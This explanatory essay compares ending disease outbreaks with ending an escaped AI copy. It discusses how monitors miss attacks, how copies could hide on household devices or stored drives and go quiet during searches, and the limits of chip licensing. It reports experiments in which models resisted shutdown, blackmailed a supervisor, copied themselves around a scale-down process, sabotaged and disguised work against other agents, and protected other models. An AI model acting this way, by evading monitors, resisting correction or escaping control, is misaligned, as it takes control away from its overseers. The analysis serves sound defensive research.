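The meningitis rule doesn't require zero cases, only a return to an acceptable level.

Even with a 42-day count, people can disagree about when an outbreak is over. Uganda, which had 20 confirmed cases in the same epidemic, declared its outbreak over on 28 July 2026. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that some observers objected because the last patient had left hospital only 12 days before. In the August edition of its bulletin, WHO explained that Uganda had counted from 16 June, when the last patient infected inside the country went home, because the later patient had caught the virus abroad. WHO started a new 42-day watch from the later patient's discharge, and WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026) announced the end of the outbreak on 27 August.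 The same day, Cullinan's *Four DRC Health Zones Mark 42 Days With No New Ebola Infections* (2026) reported that four of DR Congo's 58 affected zones had also gone 42 days without a new infection. The epidemic was continuing in other zones, so one infected traveller could have restarted it in any of the four.

Djaafara and colleagues think a 42-day wait is too short when health workers miss many cases. Suppose three people are still infected. If health workers find 80% of cases, the chance of missing all three is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If they find only 30%, the chance is 0.7³, or 34%. The researchers used simulated outbreaks to arrive at their recommendation of waiting 63 days from the day the last known patient fell ill, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance. If that patient dies after eight days of illness, the current wait ends on day 50, so the proposed rule would delay even a preliminary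 declaration by 13 days.

A few survivors carry the virus for far longer than any of these periods. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, but the virus came back twice, according to WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016). *Ebola Virus Persistence in Immune-Privileged Niches* describes a man in Guinea who infected a sexual partner about 470 days after he fell ill. The virus behind Guinea's 2021 outbreak closely matched the one from the 2014–2016 epidemic, and *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection* concludes that it had probably survived in one person for about six years. Forty-two days without a new case are good evidence that patients have stopped infecting one another, but weak evidence that no reservoir, such as a survivor, still carries the virus.

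### How experts certified the end of smallpox

Declaring the end of smallpox required stronger evidence, because countries wanted to stop vaccinating and a mistaken declaration would have left more people unprotected every year. *The Certification of Eradication*, from *Smallpox and its Eradication*, explains that WHO required at least two years without a case in countries that were actively searching. WHO's experts chose two years without much discussion, but experience later supported the choice. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers had found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought the disease had gone, and never later than that.

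Smallpox could hardly have gone unnoticed for two years. No animal carried the virus, and it did not lie dormant in people who had recovered. Infections without obvious illness were rare and did not spread. The virus needed an unbroken chain of people with a conspicuous rash to survive, which over a long period would have meant many hundreds of cases.

Searchers still looked for unreported patients. They checked people for pockmarks and sent samples from suspicious rashes to laboratories, and WHO eventually offered a reward of $1,000 for a case. Commissions of experts then judged each country's evidence. The experts worked for neither that country nor WHO, which had an interest in announcing success. On 8 May 1980, the World Health Assembly accepted that smallpox had been eradicated. *Post-eradication Operations* reports that WHO followed up 131 rumours of smallpox over the next seven years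 and found them all false. Many of the patients had chickenpox.

The certification of smallpox eradication covered the disease but not the virus kept in laboratories. *The Certification of Eradication* calls destroying every stock in every laboratory "impracticable and unenforceable". WHO instead persuaded laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and the number known to hold the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to four by the end of 1981. But this count couldn't include forgotten stocks. In 2014 staff found old vials of smallpox in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, and two still contained live virus.

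### Signs of an AI copy

If an AI still depends on its developer or another provider, the provider's records are the best place to look. This applies to hosted-model copies and to an AI that only acts on outside systems. The provider can search those records months later, as Anthropic did in 2026.

However, the monitor reading the records may have blind spots. Axios described a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack in each trial, it would have missed only about one attack in a thousand all ten times. As with the Ebola test, a monitor that misses something once may keep missing it, so investigators need a different kind of check.

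The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Most of these are behaviours, so they help only if someone can observe the model. To find a copy that includes the model's weights on a stranger's machine, investigators would depend more on the traces it leaves in networks, bills and hardware.

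Large file transfers are one such trace. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could watch for traffic from secret AI training spread across many sites, though a skilled operator might disguise it. The providers' traffic records could also help find escaped copies.

A copy that rents computers needs an account and a way to pay. The cloud company's records may link several copies through a shared card, email address or login location. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. Such checks make renting harder for a copy with no documents, but they don't stop one that takes over a real customer's account. In that case, the first sign may be an unexpectedly large bill for the customer.

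| Sign | Copy in a data centre | Small model on household devices |
|---|---|---|
| Large transfers | Often visible to a company that monitors its network | A 13 GB file could pass for a film or a game |
| Unusual computing load | Expensive processors doing work nobody ordered | A slow or warm box that its owner may ignore |
| Cloud customer records | An account, though perhaps a stolen one | None |
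| Payments | Rent, or a bill sent to the victim | A little extra electricity |
| Chip tracking | Possible if the authorities track those chips | None, because the device uses ordinary chips |

Customer records, payments and chip tracking are almost useless for finding small models on household devices, and the other two signs become weak. Investigators are left with the traffic between devices. An internet provider handles the traffic of thousands of homes, much as a sewage works handles their waste. It could look for television boxes that scan for other devices or upload unusually large files. If one model ran across boxes in several homes, the boxes would also have to exchange data constantly to produce each word. Unlike a sewage sample, traffic records can lead investigators to a particular customer, which makes them more useful but also more intrusive. Researchers can also set up decoy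 devices and wait for a worm to attack them, as they did with Mirai, but decoys find only copies that are trying to spread.

### Chips that need permission to run

Tracking is most promising for specialised AI chips. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and a small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. *The Closing Window* argues that newly made chips are therefore much easier to track than those already sold, particularly smuggled ones. It recommends that governments find existing stockpiles and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

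Under the Center for a New American Security's 2024 licensing proposal, chips would also need authorisation to work. In one possible design, each chip has a secret key built in. An authority sends it a digitally signed licence with an expiry date, and the chip checks the signature before running. The chip stops when its licence expires unless a new one has arrived.

*The Closing Window* proposes that future chips should run only after their location has been verified, using a mechanism that nobody can turn off. A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A slower reply is less informative because the network might have caused the delay.

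By late 2026 these ideas were still some way from general use. *The Closing Window* says chip monitoring has to get beyond "prototypes and demonstrations" and become strong enough to resist attacks by governments. In September Axios still described the licensing scheme as a proposal.

A licence also doesn't show which model a chip is running. A copy that broke into an authorised data centre could use its chips until somebody noticed, or until the authority refused to renew the licence. Ending the licence would also stop the data centre's ordinary work. Older chips without the mechanism would keep running.

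### What delay costs

At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that led to a shutdown. Those agents weren't copying themselves. As an illustration, suppose that one AI copy had escaped on the first day, and that the number of copies doubled every three days. In 54 days it would double 18 times, giving

2¹⁸ = 262,144 copies

if nothing limited growth. Something probably would. With only 10,000 suitable machines, for example, even unhindered doubling would use them all in about 40 days.

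Growth also gives defenders more chances to notice a copy. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being noticed on any given day. The chance that at least one had been noticed would reach 50% by day 22, when about 160 copies were running. If better monitoring raised the daily chance to one in 100, that point would come on day 12, with about 17 copies running. Discovery would come only ten days earlier, but defenders would have about a tenth as many copies to remove. This assumes that whoever notices a copy understands what it is.

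### When silence is evidence

Whether a quiet period means anything depends on how likely a survivor would be to show itself. Let a be the probability, before the wait, that something remains, and let u be the chance that it would stay unnoticed throughout. After a wait in which nobody finds anything, the probability that something remains is

au / (au + 1 − a).

Suppose a is 20%. For a disease like smallpox, u might be 2%, so the quiet period would cut the probability to 0.5%. For a copy stored on a disconnected drive, u is 100%, so the probability stays at 20%, and waiting another ten years would make no difference unless the drive failed.

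The hardest difference between the two kinds of escape is that most infections run a known course, while a stored AI copy does not. In most infections, the patient falls ill, recovers or dies, and passes on the infection within a limited time. HIV and the rare long-term Ebola infections are exceptions, and doctors need other ways to look for them. A stored AI copy has no incubation period that officials could double to decide when the escape is over, and it doesn't need to reproduce to survive.

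A worm that is still spreading is easier to rule out. Suppose a worm maintains 20 copies by spreading to new devices as owners clean old ones, and each copy has a 1% chance of being noticed each day. The chance that all of them stay unnoticed for 42 days is 0.99⁸⁴⁰, or about one in 4,600. Officials could reasonably set a waiting period before declaring that such a worm had stopped, if they had good estimates of how likely its copies were to be noticed. They would have to deal with stored weights separately, as WHO did with laboratory stocks of smallpox.

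It is easier to tell when an incident is over if the AI only acted on outside systems. Once the developer has stopped every run and the victims have replaced their credentials, no copy is left to wait for. Copies that rely on a hosted model can leave dormant programs behind, but these can't resume without a working key and a model to call.

### Can anyone prove that every copy is gone?

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody can currently verify that an AI model has been deleted. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but not that nobody copied its contents beforehand. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process might not be enough, because someone could in principle reconstruct the weights from physical signals, such as a chip's power use, without copying the file. Monitoring that begins after the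 authorities learn of a dangerous model can't rule out an earlier theft either.

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. If a developer trains one anyway, the authorities should at least monitor what the developer runs on its computers, even after it promises to delete the weights.

The argument is strong if verification means proof. But responders often have to act on the probability that a hidden copy remains, which depends heavily on how many people had access to the model. Suppose each of them had an independent 2% chance of secretly keeping a copy.

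| People who had access | Chance that nobody kept a copy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 500 | 0.004% |

The 2% is a guess, and nobody knows how to measure it. With only five people, investigators could reduce it a lot by questioning each person, searching their devices and checking every transfer from the few machines that held the weights. If the only outside connection ran at ten megabits a second, sending a terabyte would have taken more than nine days. Compression would shorten that, and somebody might have carried the weights out on a drive. Even so, investigators could become justifiably confident that no hidden copy remains, which they could never do for a model with thousands of downloads.

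Counting the people who had access to the weights helps less if the AI did the copying. Even if only five employees had access, the weights could be on any machine the AI reached, and that machine's owner may not know. Investigators would then need complete network records from the time of the escape.

How much confidence is enough depends on the model. Barnett is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, and with convincing rival governments, which may not accept a 10% chance that the other side kept a copy. For a worm running a small model like those in the 2026 experiments, governments could probably tolerate some forgotten copies if owners had patched the machines it used. They already tolerate the possibility of forgotten smallpox vials, although a vial does nothing until somebody opens it and producing more virus takes a laboratory, while a forgotten model file needs only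 a suitable computer.

### RAND's exercise

Responders may have to act before they know what they are looking for. In RAND's two-hour exercise, Smith and colleagues gave players, including current and former officials, a scenario in which a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against their users. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world.

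In every run, the players first tried to work out who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, the players would have treated it as an act of war and prepared to confront China around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, the players would have wanted China in an international coalition. If rogue AI agents were responsible, the players would have needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. Mistakenly mobilising against China could have destroyed the cooperation needed to contain the AI.

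The players looked for steps that would be sensible whoever had attacked, which they called "no-regret" options. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected systems on a large scale, and they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first. They wanted secure backup communications, a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and specialists who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Many of those specialists work for AI companies.

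A week later in the story, the organisers told the players that AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide. The exercise therefore shows how much depends on identifying the attacker, but not how long that would take in a real incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, identifying the attacker took about a week.

RAND's separate report on emergency preparedness, by Somani and colleagues, proposes starting with a shared definition of loss of control and agreed criteria for detecting it. Governments would track computing resources and share information with developers. Developers would decide in advance who must respond to which warning, rehearse those procedures and prepare ways to contain an AI quickly. The report also recommends protecting employees who raise concerns, and that governments consider requiring developers to report risks and incidents. It emphasizes open-weight models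 because people can change and run them with little oversight.

Uganda's experience supports making reporting compulsory. Some of its officials had argued against declaring an Ebola outbreak because of the harm to the economy, and allAfrica reports that the United States kept travel restrictions in place after Uganda had contained the outbreak. An AI company that reports an escape early could similarly lose customers and face lawsuits, so it might stay quiet and hope to fix the problem before anyone finds out.

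## Resistance: pathogens evolve, AI systems can plan

Quarantine, drugs, patches and searches can all stop working if the pathogen or the AI changes in response. Viruses mutate, and drugs and vaccines can favour the versions they fail to stop. An AI agent could change its behaviour on purpose, perhaps before anyone tries to stop it.

### How influenza came to resist its main drug

Oseltamivir (Tamiflu) blocks neuraminidase, a protein on the surface of the influenza virus that new virus particles need to break away from an infected cell. The virus often makes mistakes when it copies its genes, and one such mistake changes a single building block of neuraminidase so that the drug no longer fits well. Ujike, Shimabukuro and colleagues found that blocking the changed protein took more than 260 times as much of the drug (*Oseltamivir-Resistant Influenza Viruses A (H1N1) during 2007–2009 Influenza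 Seasons, Japan*, 2010).

In a patient who takes oseltamivir, ordinary viruses mostly stop multiplying while resistant ones keep multiplying. *Oseltamivir-Resistant Influenza Virus A (H1N1), Europe, 2007–08 Season* (Meijer, Lackenby and colleagues, 2009) cites Japanese research that found resistant viruses in 7 of 43 children treated for H1N1. Those viruses did not seem to pass efficiently to other people, probably because the mutation that made them resistant also weakened them. Until 2007, laboratories found resistance in fewer than 1% of the influenza viruses they tested.

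Then a resistant H1N1 strain took over the world in little more than a year.

| Period | Resistant share of H1N1 viruses tested worldwide |
|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2008 | 16% |
| April to September 2008 | 44% |
| October 2008 to January 2009 | 95% |

In Japan the share rose from 2.6% in one season to 99.7% in the next. The review *From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms* explains that the virus had gradually acquired other mutations that made up for the weakness.

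A strain can take over like this with only a small advantage. At 16%, there were 0.19 resistant viruses for every sensitive one, and at 95% there were 19, which is a hundredfold increase in about eleven months. If influenza takes three days to pass from one person to the next, that is about 110 rounds of infection. The ratio then had to grow each round by a factor of only

100^(1/110) ≈ 1.043,

or about 4%. This is a rough figure, because the countries that sent in samples differed from one period to the next.

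Oseltamivir use may have had little to do with the spread of resistant strains. Europeans took little of the drug, yet the share of resistant viruses there rose from almost nothing to about 56% in one winter. Norway had the highest share, averaging 65%. Japan used more than 70% of the world's supply, but Ujike and colleagues found that the resistant strains that became dominant there had come from abroad. In the Japanese prefecture of Tottori, 22 of 68 viruses were already resistant in the first winter, but those local strains had disappeared by the second. Nobody knows whether treatment produced the first resistant virus that spread widely. The mutation may have been present in a strain that was spreading well for other reasons.

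The resistant strain was still sensitive to another drug, zanamivir, and the existing vaccine still matched it. The new H1N1 virus of 2009 then replaced the strain altogether, and oseltamivir worked against nearly all of the new viruses. In worldwide surveillance from 2020 to 2023, no more than 0.23% of tested viruses were resistant.

### How Omicron got past the vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. In late November 2021, almost a year after the United Kingdom authorised the first of these vaccines, scientists identified the Omicron variant, which had more than 30 mutations in its spike protein. From February 2022, Omicron made up over 98% of the virus sequences that laboratories shared, according to *Improved Neutralisation of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant following a Booster Dose*.

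Muik, Lui and colleagues (2022), in *Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron by BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine–elicited human sera*, tested blood from vaccinated people in the laboratory. After two doses of the Pfizer vaccine, their antibodies were less than 1/22 as potent against Omicron as against the original virus. Real-life protection fell less, but the drop was still large. *Using survey data to estimate the impact of the omicron variant* cites Danish figures for the first month after two doses.

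| Vaccine | Effectiveness against Delta infection | Effectiveness against Omicron infection |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 86.7% | 55.2% |
| Moderna | 88.2% | 36.7% |

If everyone is vaccinated, a vaccine with effectiveness E can stop a virus only if R is below 1/(1 − E). If we use the Pfizer figures as E, universal vaccination could have stopped a form of Delta with an R of up to 7.5, but a form of Omicron with an R of only up to 2.2. The Omicron limit also held only briefly, because protection fell quickly after the first month.

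The same figures show why immunity favoured Omicron. Among people who had just had two Pfizer doses, about 13% of the Delta infections expected without vaccination would still have happened, compared with 45% of the Omicron infections. Omicron would therefore have spread more than three times as well as Delta among those people, even if the two variants were equally contagious to everybody else.

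Vaccination still prevented many serious illnesses. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation* that protection against emergency hospital admission among adults under 65 peaked at 82.4% after a third dose, then fell to 53.6% after 15 weeks or more.

A virus can evolve resistance to a drug or vaccine, but it cannot plan ahead for one. It mutates at random, and a mutation that would defeat next year's vaccine gives it no benefit this year. Resistance can exist before doctors use a drug widely, as it did in Norway, but only by chance. Scientists can therefore prepare a vaccine or a second drug without the virus adapting in response to their preparations.

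### What planning could add

An AI agent might learn about a countermeasure before anyone used it. For example, an agent with access to a company's email could read about a planned shutdown and copy itself elsewhere first. It could also notice that people were looking for it and stay inactive while they searched. Some viruses lie dormant too, but they don't do so in response to a search.

Spare copies would make complete removal much harder. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. They would find every copy 90% of the time if there were one, 59% if there were five, and 12% if there were twenty. Each spare would also give somebody another chance to notice the escape, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to balance the risk of detection against the risk of losing every copy.

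An agent can also switch methods as soon as one fails, without waiting for a helpful mutation. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a new message board within days of OpenAI wiping the old one.

Finally, an AI can try to persuade people not to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a Claude 4 model read invented emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

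The usual argument that AI systems will resist shutdown is that almost any task is easier to finish while running, so even a system that doesn't value its own survival has a reason to stay on. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals, one of which could be to respect people's wishes. Resisting shutdown would then help with the task but conflict with that goal, so the argument needs an extra assumption about which matters more to the AI.

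The philosopher Elliott Thornley has put part of the argument in mathematical form. Thornley considers an agent that can protect its off button, leave it alone or press it. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen with the button unpressed will reliably protect the button, and one that prefers what would happen after a press will press it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad suggests that some natural ways to avoid the result involve giving up that assumption, and gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

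### Models that ignored a shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, whose later copying experiments are described above, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request would run a program to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

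The models in those runs had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When Palisade added one, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A Google DeepMind team repeated the test with clearer instructions that told the model to let itself be shut down by continuing to request problems. None of the three models tested resisted, even when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. They also complied under the original wording if the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

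These results suggest that the models resisted because they were trying to finish the task, and Palisade's researchers largely agree. But the DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, the model hardest to persuade. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied only one kind of task, that nothing in it could cause serious harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a general tendency to resist.

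For defenders, why an agent resists shutdown matters less than who writes its instructions. These experiments suggest that a developer can usually get its own agents to accept shutdown by telling them it comes first, but a criminal who releases a worm can tell it to resist shutdown. An agent that misunderstood its task could also be hard to stop if responders had no way to send it a new instruction.

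### Copying under pressure

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents copy themselves without an explicit request. They put 21 models and model variants in charge of a service on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many copies of a program across a group of machines. Each model had ten trials in each situation.

In one situation, the service received more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to bring the service's workload back to a healthy level. Starting another copy was a reasonable solution. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both solved the problem in all ten trials, but Claude made 20 copies in total and Qwen made 66. The researchers counted all of Qwen's trials as excessive and none of Claude's.

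They then told four of the models not to use any of the group's shared resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without the ban and in two with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself completely. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models generally obeyed, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials.

In another version, the researchers kept the ban and warned that they would shut down and replace an agent that failed. With this warning, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. The researchers interpret this as a worrying sign that a threat can override a rule, but with only ten trials in each version, differences that small could be chance.

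The other situation tested resistance more directly. An automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies, and the agent had to keep its service available. Adding copies to the original group helped only briefly, because the process removed them again. The agent had to set up a separate group that the process didn't control.

| Model | Trials with a new copy | Trials that ended with a separate group | Trials with too many copies |
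|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) reports nearly the same figures for the same task. The two papers share several authors and probably much of the same data, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. Of the 21 models in the second paper's table, 14 made a copy in at least half their trials, but only seven ever set up a separate group, and only two did so in at least half their trials.

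The second paper also describes an agent that added copies to the original group, saw that they kept disappearing, and moved its service to a new group. A planning system could change methods in this way against defenders. An agent running Qwen-2.5-72B only kept adding copies to the shrinking group. Another, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a working new group, noticed that the old one was still shrinking, and needlessly created a third. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten trials but moved to a separate group in only two of them.

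Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying. That seems too strong, because the instructions made continuous availability the agent's "primary mission" and told it to take "appropriate measures" if copies disappeared. A human engineer with the same instructions would probably have started more copies too. Copying beyond what the task required is more worrying, though some of it came from confusion about whether the task was finished.

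The agents also had permission to manage the machines they used, so they didn't have to break into any. The closed models ran on their providers' servers, so the agents made hosted-model copies, which the providers could have cut off. The models are now fairly old, and newer ones might copy themselves less or be much better at moving.

### Agents that disabled one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on how agents react when something gets in the way of their work. The researchers told three agents, all running the same Claude model, to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

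In every model's runs, the agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. Without being asked to attack or hide anything, they locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as something harmless.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, agents apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. But some of the Mythos agents made peace only after one had won by force, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

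The conflict was artificial, since a sensible manager wouldn't give three workers incompatible orders without telling them, although Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test. The agents were also fighting other agents, not a person trying to shut them down. The experiment is still relevant because hiding and retaliation arose from an ordinary programming job. An escaped agent might treat defenders who interrupted its work as another rival.

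### Willing and able

To make an escape harder to end, an AI must be both willing and able to resist. Most of the experiments measured only one of these. Palisade's copying experiments measured ability, because the researchers told the agents to break in and spread. Its shutdown experiments measured willingness, because resisting took little skill. Zhang and colleagues' termination test measured some of both, and many models that readily made copies could not work out how to keep them running.

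No experiment described here has shown an AI deciding without instructions to resist shutdown, then succeeding against people who were trying to remove it from well-defended machines. The Hugging Face incident came closer than the laboratory tests, because the agents regained access that OpenAI had taken away. But OpenAI didn't yet understand what was happening, and the agents could do nothing more once it stopped the runs.

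Retraining can also change whether a model is willing to resist shutdown, so a good result in a shutdown test is weak evidence of how a copy modified by a criminal will behave. Against a deliberate release, a model's inability to resist offers more protection than its unwillingness, but only until somebody can run a more capable model.

### What favours the defenders

If defenders have the same weights as the escaped copies, they can run the model thousands of times in a sealed laboratory to find out where it tends to hide, what makes it reveal itself and how it reacts when it loses a machine. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of every 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs. Anthropic reran the research model that had broken into another organisation and found that the model's decision to stop was partly luck.

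Scientists study viruses in laboratories too, but a virus keeps mutating as it spreads, whereas a model's weights stay the same when they are copied correctly. The copies' behaviour can still change, because agents may leave notes for their successors and a copy might install a different model. Studying the weights is therefore most useful soon after an escape, if defenders can identify the model and recover the instructions and notes that the copies use. A model may also behave differently in the laboratory if it detects signs of a test.

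Identical copies may also share weaknesses. Anthropic found that agents running the same model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their working version of a shared program, although they could have chosen almost any name. A decoy that fools one copy may therefore fool many others.

How similarly the copies react could greatly affect the chance of removing them all. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and a method has a 90% chance of removing each one. If the copies react independently, about 100 will survive, and the chance of removing them all is practically zero. If they react identically, there is a 90% chance that none survive and a 10% chance that all do. Real copies would fall between these extremes, since Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than those in its tests. But similarity would give defenders a chance of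 removing every copy at once, which they rarely have against a virus that varies from patient to patient.

False information might work against the copies too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Less capable models are also the most likely to fit on household devices, where copies are hardest to find, so those copies may be among the easiest to mislead.

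Defenders can use AI agents as well, and a large company or government can give them far more computing power than an escaped copy is likely to have. Anthropic tested two ways of using agents to find security holes. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 holes, while agents working separately found 21. The team used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code, so teamwork alone doesn't explain the gap. The two methods had only 12 holes in common, which suggests defenders would find more by using both.

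Whether AI agents would reliably act against other AI agents is less certain. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents had tried to report or stop the others on the message board. Before relying on a model to find escaped copies, defenders would need to test whether it would switch off a copy of itself.
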